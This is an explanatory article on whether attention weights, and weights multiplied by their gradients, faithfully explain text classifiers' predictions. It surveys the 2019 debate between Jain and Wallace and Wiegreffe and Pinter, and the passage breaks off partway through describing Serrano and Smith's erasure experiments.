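# Attention weights multiplied by their gradients, and whether attention explains a model's predictions

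## Up to 2018: how attention works and why its weights were read as explanations

Attention is a component of neural networks that gives each part of an input a number, called its attention weight, and blends the parts in proportion to those weights. It was introduced to language processing in 2014 in a machine translation system, and within a few years it was a standard part of systems for text classification, question answering and image captioning. Attention weights are never negative and the weights over one input sum to 1, so they look like shares of credit divided among the words. Many researchers read them that way, shading each word of a text by its weight and taking the darkest words as the reasons for the model's prediction.

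In 2019 several groups tested whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, concluded that they don't for most of the models examined. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, found that multiplying each weight by its gradient, which is how fast the output changes as the weight changes, often ranked inputs by importance better than the weight alone. This product is called scaled attention, or α∇α. It is different from scaled dot-product attention, which is a formula for computing the weights.

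### The attention layer

The model at the centre of the early dispute is a text classifier with a single attention layer. Suppose that it sorts film reviews into positive and negative. The model first looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each word, the word's embedding. An encoder turns the embeddings into a second set of vectors, h₁ to hₙ, one for each position in the text. The attention layer computes a score eᵢ for each hᵢ, and a function called softmax converts the scores into weights:

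αᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(eⱼ)

The layer then multiplies each vector by its weight and adds up the results:

c = Σᵢ αᵢhᵢ

The final part of the model receives only c, and from it computes a probability for each class.

For the phrase "a dreadful film", scores of 0, 2 and 1 would give weights of about 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. Because of the exponential, a word that scores one point higher than another always gets about 2.7 times the weight. A long text therefore tends to have a few large weights and many tiny ones, though none is exactly zero.

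Two formulas for the score are common, and both compare hᵢ with a further vector q, the query. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, introduced the additive form:

eᵢ = vᵀ tanh(W₁hᵢ + W₂q)

Here the model learns the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the vector v during training, and tanh squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. The dot-product form multiplies hᵢ and q entry by entry and sums the results. Its scaled version, familiar from transformers, also divides by the square root of m, the number of entries in each vector:

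eᵢ = (hᵢ · q) / √m

According to *Is Attention Explanation?*, a survey by Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, the two forms generally give the same results, but the second runs faster on some tasks.

In translation, the query q represents the state of the unfinished translation, and in question answering it represents the question. A classifier that receives a single text has no second input to serve as the query. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, note that q is then either a learned vector that is the same for every text or absent from the formula.

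The meaning of a weight αᵢ depends heavily on the encoder, because the weight applies to the vector hᵢ and only indirectly to the word at position i. A recurrent encoder reads the text one word at a time and carries a running summary forward. The usual bidirectional version reads in both directions and joins the two summaries at each position, so every hᵢ holds information about the whole text, with an emphasis on nearby words. A convolutional encoder mixes in only close neighbours, and Serrano and Smith used one with windows of three and five words. In the averaging models that Jain and Wallace used for contrast, each embedding passes separately through the same small transformation, so hᵢ depends only on word i.

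This mixing of information from other words is called contextualisation. In a recurrent model, the vector at "film" can encode that the previous word was "dreadful", so a high weight at "film" does not necessarily mean that the word "film" itself mattered.

### Heat maps

Bahdanau and colleagues added attention to their translation system to improve its translations, not to explain them. Earlier systems encoded the whole source sentence as one vector of fixed length and did badly on long sentences. With attention, the system builds a new vector c for each word of the translation. After training on sentences of up to 50 words, it scored 26.75 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, against 17.82 for a comparable network without attention.

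Bahdanau and colleagues plotted the weights, a by-product of translation, as grids for four sentences, with English words along one side, French words along the other, and shading for the weight. Most of the weight lay along the diagonal, since the two languages mostly keep the same order. The pattern changed where the order differs. For "European Economic Area", the French "zone" lined up with "Area", and the weights then moved back through the English phrase one word at a time. When the system translated "the man" as "l'homme", the weight for "l'" fell on "man" as well as "the". This makes sense because the choice between "le", "la", "les" and "l'" depends on the noun. Bahdanau and colleagues read the grids as showing which source positions the model "considered more important" for each French word. Translation suits this kind of reading because anyone who knows both languages can judge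 which words correspond and check the weights against that.

Classification has no such standard, but researchers adopted the practice there too. In *Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2016) built a classifier with two attention layers, one over the words of each sentence and one over the sentences of the document. They described the learned query as a fixed question, "what is the informative word", put to every text. The classifier beat earlier systems on six datasets. Attention accounted for a modest part of the improvement, adding between 0.6 and 1.6 percentage points of accuracy over the same network with plain averages in place of the weights.

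Yang and colleagues presented a second benefit, insight into which words and sentences contribute to a decision, and supported it with heat maps. In restaurant reviews, the large weights fell on "delicious", "amazing" and "terrible". In a question about why zebras have stripes, which the model correctly classified as science, they fell on words such as "camouflage" and "predator". They also plotted the weights of single words across many reviews. The weights for "good" were mostly low in one-star reviews and increased with the rating, while "bad" followed the opposite trend. They concluded that "good" plays a more important role in favourable reviews. The plots show that the weights vary with context, but neither the plots nor the heat maps measure how much a prediction depended on a word. The heat maps are appealing because they highlight words a person would also have chosen.

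By 2018 researchers routinely read attention weights as explanations. They used them to debug a system's individual decisions and to find the typical traits of whole datasets, such as satirical news. Jain and Wallace listed six papers that had claimed interpretability for attention, and admitted that one of the two of them had done the same. They summed up the common view by quoting *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016), which called attention "an important way to explain the workings of neural models". The quotation omits the qualification that follows, "at least for tasks with an alignment modeled between inputs and outputs", which covers translation and summarisation, the original's examples, but not sorting reviews by sentiment.

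Even in translation, the highest attention weight did not always fall on the corresponding source word. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, checked whether the source word with the highest weight was the one that a conventional word-alignment program had linked to the output word. The two matched between 72.5 and 78 per cent of the time in five language directions, but only 14.9 per cent of the time from German into English. In the example they printed, the weights were consistently one position away from the right word. The translations were still good, and Koehn and Knowles knew of no intuitive explanation for the mismatch. Serrano and Smith later pointed to the recurrent encoder, which can shift a word's information into a neighbouring vector.

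Ghader and Monz (2017), in *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?*, compared the attention weights of a German-to-English system with alignments made by hand and found a less dramatic but more systematic departure. The weights matched the alignments closely for nouns. The average mismatch was almost twice as large for verbs, yet the system predicted verbs more accurately than nouns. They argued that this was because translating a verb well requires information from elsewhere in the sentence. If so, the weights were useful for translation, but it would be a mistake to read them as a list of word correspondences.

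### The claim in dispute

Serrano and Smith stated the claim behind the heat maps as a ranking, in which an item with a higher attention weight than another was more important to the model's output for one prediction on one text. Jain and Wallace printed a heat map of a negative film review in which the word "waste" stands out, from the phrase "what a waste of time". Someone who accepts the claim will conclude that "waste" contributed more to the prediction than any other word in the review.

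The meaning of "items" is somewhat ambiguous. For Jain and Wallace, they are the words of the input. Serrano and Smith used a less demanding test that considered only the vectors hᵢ entering the attention layer, whatever the encoder has mixed into them. The difference hardly matters in an averaging model, but in a recurrent model the weights could rank the vectors perfectly and still be misleading about the words.

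A separate claim is that attention shows something about how a model works in general. Bibal and colleagues distinguish local explanations, which concern a particular decision, from global ones, which concern the model's overall behaviour, and say most of the dispute is about local explanations. Studies of transformers have found, for example, that certain attention components regularly connect verbs with their direct objects. Such a pattern can hold across thousands of sentences without showing which words decided any single output. Bastings and Filippova see no good reason to use attention weights to find the words that mattered, but they still consider the role of attention in a model worth studying.

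### Faithful and plausible explanations

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning. They give the example of a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation shows how the model reached its prediction. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

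An explanation can help people use a model well without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a hypothetical system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg also want human judgement kept out of tests of faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation. By this standard, the restaurant heat maps of Yang and colleagues are evidence only of plausibility.

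Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation simplifies, so a critic can always find an input on which it fails. It is more useful to ask how faithful a method is for particular models and inputs.

### Measuring what mattered

To test the ranking claim, one needs some other measure of how much an input mattered. Gradients supply one. A gradient is a rate of change. Suppose that the attention weight on "waste" goes up from 0.30 to 0.31 while everything else stays fixed, and the probability of "negative" goes up from 0.900 to 0.902. The output has risen by 0.002 for a change of 0.01, so the gradient is about 0.2. Standard software obtains such rates for all the weights at once, by working backwards through the network from the output. For an attention weight the result is the attention gradient:

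∇αᵢ = ∂y/∂αᵢ

where y is the model's output for the predicted class. A negative value means that more weight on that vector would lower the output.

The same calculation works for the numbers in a word's embedding, and it is the starting point for several input saliency methods, which trace an output back to the input words. Bastings and Filippova stress that a gradient alone measures sensitivity, which is how strongly the output would react to a change in the input. Multiplying the gradient by the input estimates what that input contributed. In both cases the gradient describes small changes, and removing a word entirely may have a quite different effect.

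Erasure tests measure a word's effect by removing it. Li and colleagues deleted words from sentences and recorded how the probability of the correct label changed. In a recurrent sentiment classifier, "masterpiece" and "dreadful" were among the words whose removal lowered that probability most. Removing other words helped, and the model did better on "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer" without "bonehead". Li and colleagues also trained a second model to find the smallest set of words whose removal would change the predicted class. Serrano and Smith later used this kind of change, called a decision flip, to compare rankings.

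DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of datasets for testing explanations, turned erasure into two scores that many later studies use. Both apply to a rationale, the part of the input that an explanation picks out as the reason for a prediction. Let m(x) be the model's probability for the predicted class on the full text x, and let r be the rationale. Then:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

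sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

If the model gives "negative" a probability of 0.90 on the full review, 0.35 without the rationale and 0.85 on the rationale alone, comprehensiveness is 0.55 and sufficiency is 0.05. A good rationale has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Sufficiency is easy to read backwards because it measures how much the predicted probability falls when the rest of the text is removed. Negative comprehensiveness means that the model became more confident without the rationale.

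Attention weights and gradients score every word, so extracting a rationale from them requires a cutoff. DeYoung and colleagues kept the highest-scoring words, up to the average length of the human-marked rationales in the same dataset. Alternatively, they kept the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of words and averaged the results. They reported the same measures for random scores as a baseline, because the measures depend on the model as well as the explanation.

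Jacovi and Goldberg point out that tests of this kind assume that different parts of the input contribute independently. This assumption often fails for language. If a review calls a film both "dreadful" and "awful", the model may need only one of the two words to classify the review as negative. Deleting either word would then barely change the output, and both would appear unimportant in a test that removes one word at a time.

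## 2019: Jain and Wallace's case against attention, and Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights faithfully explain a model's predictions, they should rank words in much the same order as other measures of importance do, and very different weights should lead to a different prediction. They tested both expectations on film reviews, news articles, newsgroup posts, tweets about the side effects of drugs, hospital discharge summaries, questions about short texts, and pairs of sentences. Average text length ranged from 8 to about 2,200 words across the datasets. Their main model had a recurrent encoder and additive attention, and they compared it with averaging models.

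Wiegreffe and Pinter replied later in 2019 with *Attention is not not Explanation*. They had already published the theoretical part of their argument as a blog post, and Jain and Wallace had revised their paper to address some of it. For their experiments, Wiegreffe and Pinter rebuilt the recurrent model and used six of the classification datasets. They accepted the finding about rankings but disputed what follows from the finding about different weights.

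### Agreement with other measures of importance

Jain and Wallace compared attention with two other measures. The first was the absolute value of the gradient of the output with respect to each word, computed with the attention weights held fixed. The second was leave-one-out, an erasure test that deletes one word at a time.

They compared rankings of the words in a text using Kendall's τ. This is the number of word pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.40 means the rankings agree on the order of 70 per cent of the pairs.

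The table shows the mean τ for six of the datasets. Where Jain and Wallace reported the classes separately, the figures are for the class coded 0.

| Dataset | Recurrent encoder: attention and gradients | Recurrent encoder: attention and leave-one-out | Averaging encoder: attention and gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences from film reviews (SST) | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| Full film reviews (IMDb) | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
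| Hockey or baseball posts (20 Newsgroups) | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Discharge summaries (diabetes) | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions about news articles (CNN) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Puzzles that require two facts (bAbI 2) | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |

Across the datasets, the mean τ between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 for recurrent encoders and from 0.48 to 0.84 for averaging encoders. Jain and Wallace suspected that contextualisation in the recurrent encoder caused the difference, and later studies investigated this possibility.

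The averaging models' higher agreement follows partly from arithmetic. In these models, word i affects the output only through its own vector hᵢ, which the attention layer multiplies by αᵢ. With the weights held fixed, the gradient for word i therefore contains αᵢ as a factor, so a word with a large weight tends to have a large gradient. However, the averaging models also showed higher agreement on leave-one-out, with a mean τ about 0.375 higher than for recurrent models, so the contrast doesn't depend on using gradients.

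τ is also sensitive to noise. Most words in a long text hardly affect the prediction, so their order is close to random, but τ counts a disagreement between two such words as heavily as one between the two most important words. Jain and Wallace acknowledged this but answered that noise should also lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out, and those two measures agreed with each other considerably better than attention agreed with either. The average difference was more than 0.2, except on the sentence-pair dataset. They did not rule out that attention and the other measures agree about the top few words, which are the ones people look at in a heat map.

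Wiegreffe and Pinter found this part of the work convincing. Others have since questioned the test itself. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, warn that scoring one attribution method against another measures their similarity, not their faithfulness. According to Bibal and colleagues, Neely and others compared five established explanation methods with attention in 2021, found only slight agreement among any of them, and concluded that agreement should not be a criterion. Bastings and Filippova found it ironic to use gradients to judge attention, since anyone who trusts gradients enough for that could use them as the explanation.

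Jain and Wallace said that neither of their measures was the ground truth. Their result still rules out using attention weights in a recurrent model as a low-compute substitute for gradients or leave-one-out. But when the rankings differ, τ does not show which is closer to what the model used. The agreement between gradients and leave-one-out is some evidence for those measures, but both measure how the output responds to changes in the input words, so we would expect them to agree somewhat.

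### Shuffled weights

To test the second expectation, Jain and Wallace kept the encoder's vectors fixed and changed only the attention weights. For each text, they first shuffled the model's weights randomly across positions 100 times and recorded the median change in the output.

If a model relies on one heavily weighted word, moving that weight elsewhere should change the prediction. Often the prediction barely changed, even when a single word had a very large weight. In the negative film review whose heat map highlights "waste", the median change in the predicted probability was 0.006.

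The clearest exception was the diabetes dataset, where the model decides whether a hospital discharge summary carries the code for diabetes. Shuffling the attention weights changed the output a great deal for patients with the code. Jain and Wallace conjectured that a few words indicate diabetes almost with certainty, and that the prediction drops when the model stops attending to them.

Wiegreffe and Pinter tested whether the models needed attention at all. They froze every attention weight in the classifier at the same value, so that the layer computed a plain average. They scored this version by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Freezing the weights lowered F1 from 0.902 to 0.879 on IMDb, from 0.938 to 0.899 on the anaemia dataset (acute or chronic anaemia, again from discharge summaries) and from 0.775 to 0.706 on diabetes. F1 barely changed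 on the other three datasets, falling from 0.831 to 0.822 on SST, from 0.942 to 0.934 on 20 Newsgroups, and from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News, where the task is to separate business from world news.

Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the two news datasets could not serve as test cases because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They dropped both and kept SST as a borderline case.

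This reply limits Jain and Wallace's claim more than it refutes it. Results from a classifier that does equally well with a plain average are weak evidence about models for which attention matters. But developers do train attention classifiers on such tasks and publish the heat maps, and the uniform test is a reason to distrust those maps. The test is also an easy first check for practitioners, because if a model performs just as well with equal weights, they have no grounds for reading meaning into the weights it learned.

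### The search for very different weights

Random shuffling might miss weights that differ greatly from the original ones but barely change the prediction, so Jain and Wallace searched for such weights directly. For each text, they looked for weights as far as possible from the original ones that kept the model's output within a small tolerance ε of its original value. They called these weights adversarial.

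The search needs a measure of distance between two sets of weights, and they chose the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD). For sets α and β with average μ = (α + β)/2, it is

JSD(α, β) = ½ Σᵢ αᵢ log(αᵢ/μᵢ) + ½ Σᵢ βᵢ log(βᵢ/μᵢ)

The divergence is 0 when the two sets of weights are identical. It reaches its maximum of log 2, or about 0.69, when they place their weight on entirely different words, and this maximum is the same for texts of any length. In the earlier example "a dreadful film", with weights of 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24, swapping the weights of "dreadful" and "film" gives a divergence of only about 0.11.

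For the output they used the total variation distance (TVD), which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the class probabilities. With two classes, this is simply the change in the probability of either one. Writing α for the original weights and α⁽¹⁾ to α⁽ᵏ⁾ for k alternatives, the search was to

maximise Σᵢ JSD(α⁽ⁱ⁾, α) + [1/(k(k−1))] Σᵢ<ⱼ JSD(α⁽ⁱ⁾, α⁽ʲ⁾)

subject to TVD(output with α⁽ⁱ⁾, output with α) ≤ ε for every i

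The first sum pushes the alternatives away from the original weights, and the second pushes them away from one another. The tolerance ε was 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering, where there are more possible answers and small differences add up. In practice they replaced the strict limit with a heavy penalty for exceeding it, then kept the most divergent alternative that stayed within ε.

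For a large share of texts, the search came close to the maximum of 0.69. In the film review, it moved the emphasis from "waste" to "was" and left the predicted probability of a positive review at 0.01. Texts with one dominant weight were slightly harder to manipulate, but every dataset contained many in which that weight could be moved without changing the prediction. Diabetes was again the exception, but only for patients with the code, for whom the alternatives that preserved the prediction stayed close to the original weights. For patients without the code, very different weights gave the same output.

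The form of the classifier explains much of this. After the attention layer, the model multiplies the blended vector c by a learned vector θ, entry by entry, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability. Because c is the weighted sum of the vectors hᵢ, the total is

θ · c = Σᵢ αᵢsᵢ, where sᵢ = θ · hᵢ

Each sᵢ is a single number, the evidence that vector i carries for the class, and the prediction depends only on the weighted average of these numbers. A different set of weights β gives exactly the same prediction if the weights add up to 1 and Σᵢ βᵢsᵢ equals the original weighted average. These two equations have one unknown per word. Softmax weights are all above zero, so they can move a little in any direction without becoming negative, and any text of three or more words therefore has infinitely many solutions.

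How far away the solutions lie depends on how the evidence is spread. Suppose the classifier computes the probability of "negative" for "a dreadful film". If the encoder has mixed "dreadful" into the vector at "film", the three vectors might carry evidence of 1, 3 and 3. The weighted average is then 2.82, which gives a probability of about 0.94, and exchanging the weights of "dreadful" and "film" changes neither number. If only the vector at "dreadful" carries evidence, with values of 0, 3 and 0, the same exchange lowers the average from 2.01 to 0.72 and the probability from 0.88 to 0.67. The diabetes results are consistent with this, since a summary that contains a decisive word resembles the second case, while a summary with no such word has similar evidence everywhere.

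Wiegreffe and Pinter made the same point about degrees of freedom. The classifier reduces the 179 numbers from an average IMDb review to one, so they were not surprised that Jain and Wallace found what they were looking for. They also observed that random shuffling had much more effect on the CNN questions, the task with the most open-ended answers.

### Weights that a trained model would produce

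Wiegreffe and Pinter mainly objected that an attention distribution "is not a primitive". A trained component computes the weights, and training adjusts its parameters together with those of the encoder and the output layer. Jain and Wallace had replaced the computed weights with others chosen separately for each text, so they had not shown that any model would produce the alternative weights. They had conceded in their paper that such weights might be very unlikely under the attention component. Ju and colleagues later went further than either side and, as Bibal and colleagues report, argued that a model with manipulated weights is not a trained model.

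A fair comparison also needs to allow for ordinary variation between models, because neural networks start training from random values and a different random seed can lead to different weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the same classifier with eight seeds and measured how far the attention weights diverged. On SST they hardly changed, so the adversarial weights there were unusual. For diabetes patients without the code, the weights already varied widely from seed to seed, so the large divergences that Jain and Wallace had found for this group were much less notable. But if retraining a model changes which words the heat map highlights while its predictions stay the same, a developer has little reason to base an explanation on any one map.

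They then trained whole models to reproduce the original model's outputs while keeping their attention weights far from the original ones. A single setting controlled the balance between these two aims. Because each model used the same parameters for every text, the attention weights could no longer be chosen to suit each text separately.

Such models existed for all four remaining datasets. The table lists the most accurate ones whose weights had an average divergence of at least 0.4 from the original weights.

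| Dataset | F1, original model | F1, model trained to attend differently | Average change in output (TVD) | Average divergence of weights (JSD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.015 | 0.409 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.017 | 0.481 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.823 | 0.036 | 0.514 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.906 | 0.014 | 0.405 |

On IMDb, they could raise the divergence to 0.615 and still get an F1 of 0.905. At 0.691, close to the maximum divergence, F1 was 0.888, still above the 0.879 of the model with equal weights. On SST, raising the divergence barely lowered F1. On Diabetes, it was harder to raise the divergence without lowering F1. At a divergence of 0.646, F1 dropped to 0.690, below the equal-we


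ights model's 0.706.

These results support Jain and Wallace's main point but show that they overstated it. For the same divergence in attention, the trained models' outputs changed more than those in the text-by-text search, and Wiegreffe and Pinter called the earlier picture a considerable exaggeration. In one film review praising "brilliant and moving performances", the text-by-text search had put all the weight on one arbitrary word, while the trained model still spread it over several. But Wiegreffe and Pinter also confirmed that different attention patterns can accompany the same predictions, and said that this should give pause to anyone who hopes to read one true explanation from the weights. In a plain-language summary, *Explaining machine learning models for natural language* (2020), they wrote that such alternatives exist but are "not necessarily as prevalent as others have claimed",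 and that the answer depends on the task and the dataset. Bibal and colleagues add that developers can train attention maps to mislead the people who inspect them.

### Adversarial weights as guides for a simpler model

Wiegreffe and Pinter's remaining test was meant to show that the original weights contained information the alternatives lacked. They took a simple classifier that processes each word without information from its neighbours, and gave it fixed attention weights that it had not learned itself, during both training and testing. If the weights pick out informative words, the classifier should do well. The table gives its F1 score with each set of weights.

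| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple classifier itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Recurrent model trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On every dataset, the simple classifier did better with the original model's weights than with weights it learned itself. This is good evidence that training had concentrated attention on words that help with the task. The adversarial weights did much worse. On SST and IMDb they did worse even than equal weights, which means they steered the classifier away from useful words. On anaemia, however, they worked as well as the originals. Wiegreffe and Pinter attributed this to a few telltale words that an adversarial model could not easily ignore,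 and the adversarial weights were indeed closer to the originals there than on the other datasets.

Wiegreffe and Pinter took these results to mean that Jain and Wallace's alternatives are not equally good explanations. That holds if a good explanation is one that points to informative words, but less clearly if it is one that is faithful to the model. The adversarial IMDb model scored 0.905 with the same weights that lowered the simple classifier's score to 0.700. The adversarial model's recurrent encoder may have carried the relevant information to the positions that received the weight, which would not help a classifier that sees each word in isolation. In that case, the weights could still accurately show which vectors the adversarial model used.

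For the same reason, the test provides limited evidence about the original model. That model's attention weights fall on helpful words on average, across thousands of texts, but a developer who wants to know why the model rejected one review needs evidence about that model and that review. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves described the word importance this test finds as independent of the model.

### Whether an explanation must be unique

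Jain and Wallace argued that the two heat maps of the film review cannot both be right, because one shows "waste" as the word responsible for the prediction and the other shows "was". Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that attention provides an explanation, not *the* explanation, so a second explanation does not make the first one false.

In the example where the evidence for "a dreadful film" is 1, 3 and 3, the vector at "dreadful" contributed 0.67 × 3 = 2.01 of the total of 2.82, so the original weights correctly rank it first among the vectors. Swapping the two larger weights would give the same prediction, but the model did not perform that computation. The existence of other weights with the same output therefore does not show that the actual weights are unfaithful. The actual weights could also be unfaithful even if no other weights gave the same output. If the evidence were 1, 1 and 6,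 "dreadful" would have the largest weight but contribute 0.67, while "film" would contribute 1.44. The weights would then rank the vectors wrongly, whether or not other weights gave the same prediction.

Jain and Wallace's experiments do support a more modest conclusion, which they also stated. If many patterns of attention lead to the same output, one cannot say that the model made its prediction *because* it attended in one specific way, at least if "because" implies that attending differently would have changed the prediction. Someone who sees a heat map highlighting "waste" will expect the prediction to change if the model stops attending to that word, but the experiments show that for many texts it would not.

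Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, build this condition into their definition of faithfulness. A property of a case faithfully explains a prediction only if the prediction would have been different without it. On this definition, interchangeable weights are a real threat to the faithfulness of attention. Naim and Asher nevertheless allow for harmless cases of overdetermination, such as a review with several favourable passages, any one of which would be enough for a positive classification. Jain and Wallace had considered such cases and thought a model should highlight all the passages, although they accepted that others might be satisfied with one sufficient reason.

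Naim and Asher propose subtracting the part of the weights that cancels out when the attention layer adds up its vectors. They call what remains efficient attention. They took adversarial weights from Wiegreffe and Pinter's experiments that gave the same predictions as the original weights, and found that both sets reduced to the same efficient attention, up to rounding. Replacing one efficient attention pattern with another did change the predictions. This restores uniqueness, but largely by construction, because any two sets of weights that produce the same blend of vectors now count as one. It also changes the numbers that a heat map would display, so it does not defend the original weights as an explanation.

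Jacovi and Goldberg traced the disagreement to unstated assumptions. Jain and Wallace's argument relies on the assumption that a model reasons similarly whenever it makes similar decisions on similar inputs, so a method that gives different explanations for those decisions must be unfaithful. Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial models rely on a parallel assumption, that two models reason in the same way if they always make the same predictions. Both assumptions are doubtful. Ju and colleagues point out that a matching prediction is a very weak constraint on reasoning, since even random reasoning would match half the time in a task with two classes. The attention experiments were stricter because they closely matched probabilities, not just labels, but a probability is still only one number. A model trained to attend differently may have learned to reach the same outputs by another route. Its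 attention map should then look different, which would not show that either map is unfaithful.

How unique an explanation must be also depends on its purpose. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that an explanation meant only as a plausible rationale can coexist with others, and that people should then judge its quality, which Jain and Wallace had not asked anyone to do. They granted that the demand for uniqueness is well defined when the goal is to understand how the whole model gets from inputs to outputs. If the same model can make the same prediction with many different attention patterns, studying attention does not provide that understanding.

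*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) questions whether one explanation can ever be enough. In one experiment, several models learned to predict credit scores generated by a simple four-term formula. They all had little error, yet a standard attribution method gave diverging explanations for them. The paper recommends consulting a collection of explanations. Unlike in the attention dispute, the explanations here differ between models trained on the same data, and each model might still have one correct explanation of its own.

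### Intervening on attention alone

Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020), in *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, agreed with Jain and Wallace that attention is not explanation but rejected their argument. They applied the philosopher James Woodward's account of causal explanation, in which a factor explains an outcome if changing that factor would change the outcome. The change must be surgical, meaning that it leaves the other relevant factors as they were. For instance, if A affects C both directly and through B, measuring A's direct effect requires holding B constant.

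Grimsley and colleagues argued that attention weights alone can never provide causal explanations of a model's behaviour. Earlier layers compute the weights through a long series of calculations, so the relevant system is the attention layer together with those layers. Changing only the weights separates parts of that system, which they saw as the philosophical core of Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection. They attributed the problem to the structure of deep networks, not to the results of any particular experiment. The argument also covers Serrano and Smith's experiments, which erased attention weights. They also noted that adversarial weights might reflect a real causal link between inputs and output, even if people find it counterintuitive.

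They recommended explanations that don't trace causes instead, such as mathematical ones. For example, representing Königsberg as a graph can show why nobody can cross each of its seven bridges exactly once in a single walk. They did not work out what such an explanation would look like for a text classifier.

The claim that surgical intervention is impossible seems too strong. In the shuffling experiment, Jain and Wallace kept every vector hᵢ fixed, changed the weights, and let the output layer run as usual. Standard causal theory counts this as an intervention. *CRAFT* (2026), which studies models that interpret medical images, states that setting an internal variable cuts the influences that normally determine it and preserves all later calculations. The weights' normal dependence on earlier layers doesn't rule out an intervention, because an intervention deliberately overrides that dependence.

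*Beyond Visual Memory* (2026) also found an effect from changing attention, in models that answer questions about images. The experiment held the total attention on the image constant and changed only how it was distributed over the image when the model answered. This recovered some of the correct answers that the models had otherwise reached only with additional internal reasoning steps. Even ideally placed attention recovered just 49 to 60 per cent of those answers, so attention caused part of the improvement, but not all of it.

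The objection is stronger as a warning about interpretation. Changing the weights by hand shows how the rest of a fixed model responds, but not what a model would do if it had learned to attend differently, which is why Wiegreffe and Pinter trained new models. Changing them by hand also has a small technical limit. Because the weights sum to 1, raising one means either lowering others or leaving the range of values that softmax can produce.

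*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) points out that the effect of even a clean intervention may fit several accounts of what a component does. When researchers disable an attention component in a transformer, later components can partly compensate, so a component with a small measured effect may still be important. Compensation is less of a concern in the 2019 classifiers, where only the output layer follows attention. If their predictions stay the same when the attention weights change, it is because the new weighted average of the evidence is about the same as the old one.

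Researchers have not followed Grimsley and colleagues. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, describe how intervening on attention components became a key method for finding causes inside transformers. But Jain and Wallace rearranged all the weights of a text at once, so they could not tell whether the word with the highest weight mattered more than the one with the second highest. Serrano and Smith tested that ranking directly by removing weights and counting how often the model's decision changed.

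## 2019: Serrano and Smith erase attention weights and test other rankings

Serrano and Smith, working independently of Jain and Wallace at the same time, published in July 2019. They trained 24 text classifiers, erased attention weights one at a time or in groups, and recorded when the predicted class changed. If attention ranks inputs by importance, erasing the largest weights first should change the prediction quickly. Often it did not, and erasing weights in order of their gradient, ∇α, or of the weight times its gradient, α∇α, changed the prediction with fewer erasures.

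### A lower standard than Jain and Wallace's

Jain and Wallace had compared attention with the importance of the input words. Serrano and Smith tested only whether attention correctly ranks, by importance, the vectors hᵢ that enter the attention layer, which they considered the least one could expect of attention as an explanation. The layer applies its weights directly to these vectors, so if the weights fail to rank them correctly, there is little reason to trust the weights to rank the words.

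The lower standard made the experiment harder to design. *Experiment Design for Hypotheses About How NLP Models Work* (Serrano, 2024), a doctoral dissertation that revisits the study, explains that researchers often check explanation methods on texts where they know which words a model needs for the right answer. A good method should highlight those words. But an encoder can move a word's information into the vector at another position. Nobody knows in advance which vectors should rank first, so the only way to judge a ranking was to remove vectors and see what happened.

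The tests did not use the correct labels. Even when a model mistakes a four-star review for a two-star one, a faithful explanation should identify what the model based its answer on.

### Erasing a weight

The procedure starts with an ordinary run of the classifier, which gives a probability for each class. Serrano and Smith then set the attention weights of one or more vectors to zero and divided each remaining weight by the sum of those that were left, so that the weights again added up to 1. If A is the total weight removed, each surviving weight becomes

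αⱼ′ = αⱼ / (1 − A)

They used the new weights to compute a new blend c′, reran the final part of the classifier and compared the new probabilities with the original ones. They did not rerun the encoder, so the remaining vectors were unchanged.

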